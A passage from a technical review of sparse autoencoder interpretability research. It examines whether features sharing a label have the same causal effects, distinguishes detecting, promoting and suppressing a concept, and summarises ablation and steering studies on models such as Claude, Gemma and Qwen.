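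The image-model SAEs in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* left between 4.5% and 10.5% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Variance is only a rough guide to how much the missing part matters, because a small error can still strongly affect a particular behaviour.

### How much a random edit does

Almost any large enough change to a model's activations will change its output, so an effect is hard to interpret without a comparison. Danilov and colleagues made 50 random directions for each of three layers, scaled them to the peak activations of real features, and steered with them. A feature or random direction counted as having an effect if a language model found the same change in at least 10 of the 12 texts in a group, for at least two of six groups. Of the 50 random directions at each layer, 36 met this standard at the early layer, 30 at the middle layer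 and 20 at the late layer.

Passing the test is therefore weak evidence about any single feature. The kind of effect was more informative. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had effects too weak or inconsistent to classify, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. No random direction brought out the assistant's voice, so claims about features that do are better supported.

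Random features can be a stricter comparison than random directions, because they are directions that an SAE found in the model. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) used them in a study of multiple-choice questions. When the researchers steered at three increasing strengths, the effect grew at each step in 51.8% of cases for one group of selected features and 46.6% for randomly chosen active ones. This pattern therefore did little to distinguish the selected features from the random ones.

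Comparing learned features with those from a random dictionary tests whether the learned directions matter at all. *Carrying Feature Ablations* trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and paired features from ordinary SAEs with the closest features in these random-decoder SAEs. In each of three settings, it compared the effects of ablating the two features in 3,200 pairs and found no pair in which the two had nearly the same effect.

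### When the test makes the difference

If one team steered the "unknown entity" feature and another swapped in its natural values, the first would report that the feature strongly affects whether the model abstains, and the second that it has almost no influence. Two features with the same label could likewise seem to differ only because they were tested differently. Before concluding that they have different causal roles, a researcher has to test both with the same edit, at comparable strengths, on the same tokens, and measure the same outcome.

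The opposite mistake is to conclude that two features are interchangeable because they give the same result on a test that cannot detect the difference. Ablating either of two "dogs" features might leave the word's rank unchanged, even if ablating one lowers the word's logit five times as much as ablating the other. Two directions might also both pass Danilov and colleagues' steering test, which most random directions passed at the early layer.

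### Measuring how often same-label features differ

Label counts and single-feature experiments leave the central quantity unknown. What an engineer needs is the rate at which two features with the same label turn out to have different effects, compared with the rate for two features with different labels:

$$D_{\text{same}} = P(\text{effects differ} \mid \text{same label}) \qquad D_{\text{diff}} = P(\text{effects differ} \mid \text{different labels})$$

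The joint rate is the share of all pairs that have the same label but different effects. It equals $D_{\text{same}}$ multiplied by the share of pairs with the same label. About 3% of pairs in McCann's collection share a label, so if $D_{\text{same}}$ were 40%, the joint rate would be 1.2%. It would be that low mostly because so few pairs share a label, so $D_{\text{same}}$ is more useful.

A good measurement would start with features sampled at random from one SAE, since features in different layers can differ because of depth. The labels would need to come only from inputs, because if the labeller also saw the tokens that each feature promotes, pairs with matching labels would tend to have similar effects by construction. The sample would also need a limit on pairs per label, because 101 features labelled "plural nouns" form 5,050 pairs, while a label shared by two features gives one.

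The next step is to ablate each feature separately at tokens where both are active. The researcher can then compute the size of each effect and the cosine between the two effects, counting only output tokens that have a realistic chance of appearing. Ablating randomly chosen active features would provide a threshold below which an effect counts as negligible. A pair would count as different if only one effect exceeded this threshold, or if both did and their cosine was low or negative. It would be best to report these outcomes separately, because a feature with a negligible effect and a feature with an opposing effect pose different problems for an engineer. A second comparison would set each feature to a value typical of its natural activations in new texts, which would also cover pairs that are never active together.

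Two features must be compared on the same texts because one feature's effect can vary so much between texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* removed the same features in many contexts and found that few of them changed the logits in one consistent direction. Comparing one feature's effects on novels with another's on algebra textbooks would mix this variation with any real difference between the features. Splitting the shared texts in half and comparing each feature's effects on the two halves would show how much disagreement to expect from noise.

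The baseline should use pairs with different labels that are active together about as often, and about as strongly, as the same-label pairs. Without this matching, the same-label pairs might look more alike only because they occur in similar texts. If $D_{\text{same}}$ were 40% and $D_{\text{diff}}$ were 90%, a shared label would be useful though imperfect evidence of a shared effect. If they were 40% and 45%, the label would add almost nothing to knowing that both features are active on the same text. With 400 pairs in each group, the margin of error on each rate would be about five percentage points, or somewhat more if the same features appear in several pairs.

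Comparing ablations takes little computing power. In *Carrying Feature Ablations*, comparing two ablations took about 1.1 seconds per pair in the slower of two timed settings, so 10,000 pairs would take about three hours on one processor. Comparisons in a large language model would take longer, but most research groups should be able to run a few thousand.

Nobody appears to have published this measurement as of early December 2026. *Carrying Feature Ablations* comes closest, but it matched features by decoder direction and studied two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. A pair passed if the two effects differed by at most half the size of the first effect. Of 2,560 matched pairs in each setting, 12% passed in the first setting, 41% in the second and 70% in the third. When the researchers shuffled the matches among the trained features, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

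The study also tried to name features after the objects they respond to, such as a category of animal or vehicle. In its pooled counts, 29 of the 230 same-name pairs (13%) failed the test of equal effects. This is the nearest thing to an estimate of $D_{\text{same}}$, but it is probably too low for same-label features in general, because every pair had already been chosen for similar directions. More than nine in ten features received no name, and many of the pairs involve the same few features. Only one pair had two different names, so there is no baseline. The paper concludes that it has too few names to answer the question.

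A second study, *From Input to Output* (2026), wrote separate descriptions of the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs that it promotes. In 70.7% of the 215 features for which both descriptions had passed a test, the two descriptions did not express the same core concept. An input-side label is therefore usually a poor description of a feature's effect. However, two features with the same input-side label could still have the same effect as each other. For instance, both could be active on plural nouns and promote "are". $D_{\text{same}}$ could therefore be low even though most labels fail to describe effects.

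## Detecting a concept, promoting it and suppressing it

A label such as "Texas" names a feature's concept but doesn't specify its role. The feature might detect the concept (it is active when a text mentions Texas), promote it (it makes the model more likely to write "Texas") or suppress it (it makes the model less likely to write "Texas").

### Three roles for one word

A feature detects a concept if it is active on inputs that contain the concept and inactive on most others. Detection depends only on the activation $f_j(x)$, so a detection score measures it fairly directly. Promotion and suppression depend on $R_j(x, z)$, the change in an outcome $M$ when a researcher sets feature $j$ to the value $z$. If $M$ is the logit for "Texas", a feature promotes "Texas" when raising its value raises $M$, and suppresses it when raising its value lowers $M$. Ablating a promoter makes the word less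 likely, and ablating a suppressor makes it more likely.

A feature may or may not detect a concept and, separately, may promote the concept in the output, suppress it or do neither, which gives six combinations. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| | Promotes "Texas" | Suppresses "Texas" | No effect on "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on mentions of Texas | Keeps an article about Texas on its subject | Stops the model from repeating a name it has just written | Helps the model recall the state's capital |
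| Not active on mentions of Texas | Active after "Dallas is a city in the state of" | Active after "The largest US state by area is", where Texas is a tempting mistake | Unrelated to Texas |

All three features in the top row would share a label based only on inputs, and both features in a column would share a label based only on effects.

Even a feature that adds exactly the direction it detects could belong anywhere in the top row, because its effect depends on how later layers use that direction.

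Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, uses a convenient notation for some of these roles. X is a feature that detects some property, say(X) is a feature that makes the model produce an output that would activate X, and prev(X) is a feature that is active when X was present at the previous token. If X detects Texas, a labeller could reasonably call all three features "Texas".

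### "Texas" and "say Austin"

The best-known examples of "say" features come from circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to build an attribution graph, then grouped related features by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both paths lead to "say Austin" features, which promote the answer.

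The researchers chose the labels and groups before testing them. They then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

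The "capital" and "say a capital" features concern the same concept but occupy different places in the circuit. An engineer who wanted to stop the model from naming capitals would have a reason to inhibit the "say a capital" features, while the "capital" features also affect how the model processes the question.

Another experiment shows why the distinction matters for steering. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", whereas a "say California" feature should have promoted the word "California". A "say Texas" feature would be useful on a prompt such as "Dallas is a city in the state of", where the state is the answer. If an automated labeller dropped the word "say", an engineer searching for "Texas" would find both kinds of feature, and amplifying one could produce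 a different word from amplifying the other.

The same pattern appears when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes poetry. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". "Rabbit" features, which represent a word the model may use later, were active on the line break, before the second line began. Just before the final word, they helped to activate "say 'rabbit'" features, which make the model write the word immediately.

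These pairs share a topic but not a label, because the researchers included "say" wherever they thought it applied. They call the labels very rough, and estimate that their graphs provide satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Inhibition also uses negative values, which are outside a feature's natural range.

Still, a joint project by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features also become active in another model, Gemma-2-2B, on a similar prompt. They also found shortcuts from Dallas to Austin that skip the intermediate step.

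A feature's layer may indicate its role. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports an average layer of 16.4 for "say" features, compared with 6.3 for features that carried over when the researchers swapped one entity for another, such as Dallas for Oakland. These averages come from only four families of prompts, and they cannot establish the role of any one feature.

### How often detection and promotion come apart

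Researchers select circuit-tracing examples because they are informative, so the examples cannot show how common this separation is. Broader tests began with neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied its observational and interventional tests to descriptions GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts described. A single neuron may have little effect because many others carry the same information, so this is better evidence that individual neurons have little influence on a concept than that they suppress it.

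SAE features often have clearer effects, but these may not match the inputs that activate the features. Paulo and colleagues define an output feature as one that causes an easily explained property of the model's output. Their "reputation" feature, for example, is active where the next word is likely to concern reputation, but many different sentences can lead to such a word. The output follows a simple pattern, but describing the inputs would require describing how the model predicts the next word.

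To measure how well a description fits a feature's effect, Paulo and colleagues generate text with and without an intervention on the feature. A second language model, the scorer, then estimates how likely the description is given each text. The intervention score is the average difference:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{description} \mid \text{text with intervention}) - \log p(\text{description} \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

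A score above zero means that the intervention makes the description more plausible. For example, if the log-probability of "words about reputation" rises from −20 to −17, the score for that pair of texts is 3. Paulo and colleagues compare interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make any feature easy to describe by forcing the model to produce the same output every time.

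In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, this score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, which measures how well a description predicts a feature's activity. Features whose inputs were hard to describe tended to have effects that were somewhat easier to describe. The two scores used different descriptions of the same feature, one written from its inputs and the other from its effects, so the correlation doesn't show how often a good input-side label also describes the effect. Layer 32 is also fairly late in the 42-layer model, and output features may be more common in late layers.

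In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features separately on how well they captured patterns in the input and how clearly they affected the output. Few features scored high on both. Removing features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, which made it competitive with methods that learn a direction from labelled examples. Much of the poor performance of SAE steering may therefore come from choosing features that detect a concept and expecting them to promote it.

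A related comparison covers whole SAEs. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, using three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an interpretability score based on how accurately a language model could use feature descriptions to predict activity. For the steering score, they took 100 features from each SAE, amplified each one while the model followed ordinary instructions, and had a judge rate the results from 0 to 2 on three criteria:

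$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Here $C$ measures whether the concept in the description appears, $I$ measures whether the response follows the instruction, and $F$ measures whether it is fluent. Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero.

The two scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, this is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 0.298 means that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

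Some of this agreement may come from sparsity, which could affect both scores. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, the correlation averaged only 0.165, and its confidence interval included zero. The correlation is also weak evidence about individual features, because an SAE could score well on both measures if some of its features detect concepts well and others promote them well, even if no single feature does both.

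The steering score also cannot distinguish suppression from no effect. If amplifying a "Texas" feature stops the model from mentioning Texas, $C$ and the total score are both zero. A feature that does nothing would get the same score.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. They measured this with

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

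where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, and lower values mean higher confidence. Choosing features with large changes in either direction raised steering scores by about 53% on average compared with selection by the earlier output score. After this selection, interpretability no longer predicted steering performance, and the correlation was about zero. One possible explanation is that a more interpretable SAE has fewer features that do nothing, but that interpretability reveals little about which of the influential features will express the concept in their label.

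### A robot that ignores one feature and needs another

When a model's output isn't text, what a feature detects can also differ from how the model uses it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. In one of these models, π0.5, they ablated features during simulated pick-and-place tasks.

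When the researchers chose a feature because it distinguished tasks involving a concept from other tasks, ablating it left the success rate at 93%. Ablating a feature chosen because it correlated with the robot's movements lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points, to about 79%. The second feature seems to carry information about the movements and little about the concept. The researchers used different rules to choose the two features, so this is not a case of two features with one label.

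Grant and colleagues also ran a much larger set of ablations on 15,096 combinations of concept and task in five models. Ablating a single concept feature had no effect in 54% of cases for π0.5, and in 28% to 92% across the models. The unchanged 93% was therefore an ordinary result. However, at least 40% of the ablations reduced the success rate by 50 percentage points or more at most layers of the part of π0.5 that generates movements.

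This spread is more relevant to shared labels than the original pair, because the same selection rule, with concept names such as "open" and "bowl", picked out some features the robot could do without and others it needed. But a large drop in success does not show that the feature's role was to represent the concept. Robot control requires great precision, and the researchers found that some features selected this way encode general movements. Ablating these could make the robot fail at almost any task.

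### Opposite effects under one description

Most of these comparisons are between a feature that has an effect and one that has none. Features with opposite effects would be a bigger problem for an engineer, because changing them together could cancel the intended result.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers at the AI company Goodfire found a set of features in GPT-2 using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A correct completion is a two-digit number above 11. One feature was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and it suppressed numbers below 11 and promoted larger ones. Others promoted larger numbers whatever the starting year. Another detected odd numbers and promoted even ones, although parity is irrelevant to the task.

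The two features should have opposite effects on the wrong answer "08". The first should make it less likely because it is below 11, and the parity feature should make it more likely because it is even and 11 is odd. A broad label such as "two-digit numbers in dates" would be plausible for both features and would hide this difference. The researchers' descriptions are more specific and match only in topic. "Odd numbers" would be an accurate input-side label for the parity feature, but an engineer who amplified the feature to get odd numbers would get more even ones.

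*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes prediction neurons, which make tokens from a particular set more likely, and suppression neurons, which make such tokens less likely. A suppression neuron is most useful where the model would otherwise give those tokens too much probability. A neuron that promotes years and one that suppresses them could therefore both be active in sentences about dates, and a labeller who saw only those sentences might call both "years". The paper's own labels differ because its categories distinguish promotion from suppression. Neuronpedia gives its explainers lists of a unit's most promoted tokens, which could miss a suppression neuron's main effect because the tokens it affects most are at the other end of the ranking.

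Attention heads provide the clearest example of opposite effects on the same word, although they are larger components than the neurons and features that usually receive automated labels. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied a task in which GPT-2 Small has to work out that John gave something to "Mary", which Makelov and colleagues later used too. Name mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Negative name mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

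The notation for features helps explain the difference. An ordinary copying head turns X into say(X). Anthropic's notes describe how to check for this using the matrix

$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,W_E$$

where $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $W_{OV}$ determines what the head writes when it attends to a vector, and $W_U$ turns the result into logits. Each entry gives the effect of attending to one token on the logit of another. The diagonal entries therefore give the effect of attending to a token on the logit of that same token. They are mostly positive for a copying head, which also gives the matrix positive eigenvalues. For a head that opposes copying, the diagonal entries should be mostly negative.

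A head that makes the right answer less likely on one task can be useful elsewhere. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the negative heads across ordinary text and found that when earlier layers already predict a word that appears in the context, the head reduces that prediction. This keeps the model from copying too readily and makes its probabilities more accurate overall. The mechanism explained 76.9% of the head's effect.

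Suppression also complicates ablation. If a researcher removes a head that copies "Mary", the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the suppressing head suppresses it less. The total change is then smaller than the copying head's own contribution. Adding the effects of ablating each head separately would misestimate the effect of ablating both.

The label "attends to Mary" would be true of both kinds of head, but their effects on "Mary" have opposite signs. The researchers tested these effects before naming the heads, and put "negative" in one of the names. The heads are therefore an example of components with the same input-side description and conflicting effects, but not of components with the same published label.

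### Bias features and refusal features

Features related to social behaviour are more likely to interest an overseer. In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic steered 29 features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Some had the effects expected from their labels when steered within a moderate range of strengths. Others also affected biases not named in their labels. For example, steering a feature for awareness of gender bias also changed the model's age bias. Features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives tended to reduce several kinds of bias.

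An engineer who amplified every feature about bias would therefore combine features that could move the model in different directions. But the features shared only a topic, since their labels covered different subjects, including gender, politics and neutrality. The word "bias" can also cover both biased statements and discussions of how to avoid them.

The most detailed recent example is Kazei's (2026) *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, which examined questions that Qwen3-1.7B could not answer correctly. The model sometimes gave a confident wrong answer and sometimes declined to answer, usually beginning with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei used an SAE with 32,768 features to look for the components of a direction that distinguished refusals from wrong answers.

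This search produced a group of features associated with polite or cautious language. One of them, feature 2191, promotes "as" in several forms and languages. It was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of the wrong answers. Another, feature 14034, promotes words such as "Sorry" and "Oops" and was active on 97% of refusals.

Kazei then added each feature's direction to the activations at the last token of the prompt. For feature 2191, adding a vector a little less than half the typical length of the activation vector was enough to make a refusal opener the most likely first token on all 30 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly. At similar strengths, feature 14034 never made the model begin with "Sorry" or "Oops". Adding the direction of a feature associated with official language also failed to produce the vocabulary associated with that feature.

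All of these features could appear under a broad label such as "refusal", and both 2191 and 14034 might be useful in a monitor that counts refusals, but only 2191 had the expected effect on the opening. However, their individual descriptions differ, and 14034 had no visible effect rather than the opposite one. The test of 14034 checked for apologies, so it does not rule out some other influence on the answer.

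Even the effect of feature 2191 was narrower than the label "refusal" suggests. Only about a third of the answers that began with a forced opener ended as refusals. In the rest, the model began cautiously and then answered. Forcing the opening words without changing any activations gave about the same rate. "Begins a refusal with 'As'" would therefore describe the feature's demonstrated effect better than "refusal".

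Kazei also found that how well a direction detected refusals did not reliably predict how well it caused refusal openings. The direction learned by a linear probe needed about twice as strong a push as feature 2191. A second version of the probe, trained directly on the activations that the experiment changed, distinguished refusals as well as the first but had about half the causal effect.

Che and Li retested two Gemma features that have opposite roles. Under steering, the "known entity" feature suppresses refusals and the "unknown entity" feature promotes them. But the two features have different labels, and neither had a clear influence at natural values.

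Together, these cases make it plausible that some pairs of SAE features have exactly the same published label and opposite effects, especially where the label is broad or based only on inputs. However, none of the cases includes such a pair, and they do not show how common such pairs are.

### The case for features that do both jobs

Many features both respond to a concept and promote it. The most famous is the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). It was active on mentions and pictures of the bridge. When the researchers raised it to ten times its usual maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and claimed to be the bridge.

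Amplifying a feature that far shows only that it can promote the concept. Cho and colleagues' ablations of single-word features are better evidence about ordinary behaviour. In most layers, the same features both responded to a word and helped to promote it. However, choosing features by their similarity to the word's embedding probably favoured those that do both.

The steering test in *SAEExplainer* did not depend on that kind of selection. Its judge succeeded for 69% of Neuronpedia's default labels, where guessing would give 33%. Suppose that the judge knows the answer for some share $p$ of the features and guesses for the rest. Then

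$$p + \frac{1-p}{3} = 0.69$$

and $p$ is about 0.54. On this simple assumption, labels based on inputs helped to identify the effect for a little over half of the features. If most features had suppressed the concept in their label, the judge would probably have done worse than chance, because the text from the amplified feature would have contained less of the concept than the alternatives. Promotion therefore seems much more common than suppression, at least in the one Llama layer tested.

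*From Input to Output* found less agreement, with input and output descriptions sharing a core concept for only about 29% of features. The two results are compatible, because the tests differ in difficulty. A judge choosing among three options can use a loose connection between a label and a text, even if the label doesn't accurately describe the output. For example, a label about football might be enough to pick out a text about stadiums.

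The relationship between interpretability and steering also depends on the SAE's sparsity. Among the sparsest SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained, with about 50 active features per token, the correlation between the two was 0.54. In about 77% of pairs of these SAEs, the more interpretable one steered better. Among SAEs with about 520 active features, the correlation was −0.22, but with only 15 SAEs at each level of sparsity, the negative value could easily be due to chance. Results from a dense SAE may therefore understate how closely detection and promotion are related in a sparse one.

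Whether a feature that detects a concept also promotes it may depend on the concept. A text about the Golden Gate Bridge is likely to mention it again, so a feature that detects the bridge can improve predictions by promoting words about it. A plural noun is more often followed by a verb or a preposition than by another plural noun, so a feature that detects plural nouns would usually be more useful if it promoted "are" or "of". If this explanation is right, features labeled with topics should promote what their labels name more often than features labeled with grammatical categories do.

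A single feature can detect a concept at one moment and promote it at another. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a "green" feature that is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. When they added its direction at the line break before the second line of the "rabbit" poem, while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit", the word at the end of the line changed. Making the same change at other tokens had no such effect.

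## Causal roles that change with context and strength

The effect of the "green" feature depended on where in the poem Lindsey and colleagues added its direction. A feature's effect may also differ in another text or at twice the strength, but people comparing two features usually assume that each has only one effect.

### Removing one feature in many contexts

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, July 2026) measures how much a feature's effect varies between texts. The team tested three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features and trained on the residual stream after layer 12. They were a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of several sizes.

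For each text on which a feature is active, the researchers run the rest of the model twice, once from the SAE's full reconstruction and once from the same reconstruction without the feature. The difference between the two sets of logits is the feature's effect in that text. Repeating this for up to 64 texts gives a cloud of effects. The researchers then scale every effect to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and compute the average cosine between pairs:

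$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

Here $v_i$ is the scaled effect in text $i$ and $n$ is the number of texts. If $C$ is close to 1, removing the feature changes the logits in nearly the same direction across texts.

A low value of $C$ can have several causes. Suppose that removing a feature raises the logit for "are" in four texts, lowers it in four others, and changes nothing else. The eight effects lie on one line, but $C$ is −8/56, or about −0.14. The researchers therefore check for other patterns, including effects at both ends of a line, a few clusters of directions, and a subspace of few dimensions. They call a cloud of effects diffuse if it spreads over many dimensions. Some clouds fit none of these descriptions.

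### Facts and operations

Hoang and colleagues compared features with two kinds of role. They call a feature value-like if it is tied to a stable fact. For example, the model should complete "The city of Paris is located in the country of" with "France". They looked for a set of features that, when set to their values from the same sentence about Tokyo, would change the answer to "Japan" without changing the model's answers about other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris.

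A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the text contains. In one task, the prompt contains the random words "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged" and later repeats the first five. The correct answer is "enlarged", because that word followed them the first time. Other tasks involve arbitrary labels for words, rules about invented categories, and translation, which also draws on stored knowledge. The researchers selected features that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of the prompts for a task.

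Ablating nine of these features together in the TopK SAE reduced accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine random features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

The table shows the shapes of the effect clouds. It includes value-like features only if they have at least eight usable texts, and it counts a pointer-like feature once for each task that selected it.

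| Features | Number | One direction | Few dimensions | Diffuse | No description fits | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 0.1% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 61.7% | 0.2% |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 1.2% | 36.3% | 23.7% | 37.8% | 0.9% |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 0.3% | 30.3% | 25.8% | 43.4% | 0.2% |
| Pointer-like, ReLU | 135 | 0% | 0.7% | 21.5% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Pointer-like, TopK | 50 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 0% |
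| Pointer-like, Matryoshka | 54 | 3.7% | 1.9% | 48.1% | 46.3% | 0% |

Very few features of either kind have effects in one consistent direction, and even fewer cleanly reverse direction. Only 14 of the 10,632 value-like features had effects that lay along one line and pointed both ways, as would happen if a feature promoted some tokens in one text and suppressed the same tokens in another.

The two kinds differ mainly in how often their effects occupy a few dimensions, which happened for about 19% of value-like features and 1% of pointer-like ones. The low rate for pointer-like features makes sense if they help the model copy words. Removing such a feature should make "enlarged" less likely in one text and some other word less likely in the next. Those two effects are perpendicular, so $C$ would be close to 0 even if the feature did the same job every time. Features that represent facts can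 also have varied effects. The researchers suggest that removing a feature for France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

Part of the difference may come from sample size, though. Some value-like features had only eight texts, and any eight effects fit in eight dimensions, the largest subspace the method can detect. Pointer-like features are active on nearly every prompt, so they probably had the full 64 texts. The selection of value-like features was also loose: it included 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary, and most of them are very unlikely to be specific to countries.

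The measure may also make features look less consistent than they are for practical purposes, because it counts tokens that have no chance of appearing, as the first comparison of the two "pone" features did. A feature with a diffuse cloud could still lower the logit for "are" in every text. The results come from one layer of one model, but they show that a feature can be reliably active and contribute to correct answers without having a single direction of effect that another feature could match.

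### One direction at several strengths

Changing the strength of an intervention can also change what a feature appears to do. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) argues that researchers often miss this because they check a label by steering one feature at one typical strength.

Their main example is a feature of Qwen3-1.7B with the label "AI self-disclaimer". It activated most strongly on answers that typically opened with a phrase such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers added multiples of the feature's direction at every token while the model answered eight questions, such as "Are you sentient?", twelve times each. For comparison, a typical residual stream vector on their prompts had a length of about 1,577.

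| Amount added | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers flagged as broken | Word variety (unsteered = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1 |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 |

With the feature amplified to +500, the model often dropped the disclaimer and wrote in a contemplative voice, calling itself "deep in contemplation and introspection". Words associated with introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. If the feature simply promoted disclaimers, amplifying it should not have made them rarer.

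Much of this contemplative text was repetitive. The usual automatic check for very short answers and immediate repetition flagged nothing at +500, but word variety had fallen by more than half. Only 12 of the 96 answers were fully coherent, with reasonably varied wording and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

A feature of Gemma-2-2B-it, whose label combined disclaimers with comparisons to humans, gave a cleaner result. Subtracting 200 times its direction lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written mainly as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Word variety stayed at 98% of its normal level. Most answers therefore used "we" and still contained a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the change as one voice replacing another.

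The Qwen result also depends on the original label, and some of the apparent change of role may come from that label being poor. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the feature's most activating answers to two new labellers, both instances of Claude Opus 4.7. Both described introspective reflection, without mentioning disclaimers. With that label, a contemplative voice at +500 would be much less surprising.

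Two labellers who saw twelve steered answers produced at +500 both wrote "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". The words "applied indiscriminately to any topic" were new, and an engineer could use them to predict that amplifying the feature will also affect recipes and instructions for changing a tyre. But the labellers could notice this only because the steered answers came from a mixture of prompts, while the original answers all came from introspective questions. A fairer comparison would also include labels for unsteered answers to the same mixture.

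The researchers set the steering strengths relative to the length of the residual stream vector, not the features' natural activations, so the experiments don't show that either feature produces the second voice in ordinary use.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector to steer a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, set by the vector's length. At one length, for example, it made responses negative in sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but together steer towards an unrelated third one.

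Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so they show what a model's later layers allow, not what SAE features usually do. To the objection that such vectors are unnatural, Hewitt replies that there is no good reason to call SAE directions more natural, and invites critics to define the term. This fairly challenges the general claim that directions have fixed meanings, but it doesn't establish how often a feature's role changes within its natural range, which is what matters for a shared label.

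### Features that matter together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered three Qwen features together, labelled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". When they subtracted 500 times the direction of only one feature, the model still wrote intact recipes and practical instructions. When they subtracted all three, it wrote text with the form of a recipe but nonsense codes where the ingredients should be. They conclude that the model can do without any one of the features but needs at least some of them to fill a text with sensible content.

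The combined edit was also larger. The three directions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so the length of their sum is

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)} \approx 1.91$$

Subtracting each at a strength of 500 is therefore like subtracting one direction at a strength of about 955. To separate the effect of size from that of direction, the researchers also subtracted each of 50 random directions at a strength of 1,000, which changed the length and angle of the residual stream vector by about as much.

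| Edit to Qwen | Answers with nonsense codes |
|---|---|
| All three features, −500 each | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| "Philosophy-of-mind" feature alone, −1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Random directions, −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |

The size of the edit doesn't explain the codes, since random directions almost never produced them. Five other sets of three features, matched for size and angle, produced none in 360 answers. General damage to the text was less specific to the original three features. All five other sets triggered the standard check for broken text more often, at rates from 8.3% to 54.2%, compared with 4.2% for the original three.

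The evidence that the features matter mainly in combination is weaker. The confidence intervals for the first two rows of the table just touch. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, subtracting three features together broke 20.8% of answers to practical questions, while subtracting one feature by a similar total amount broke 12.5%. The confidence intervals for these two rates overlap heavily. Random directions of the same size broke none.

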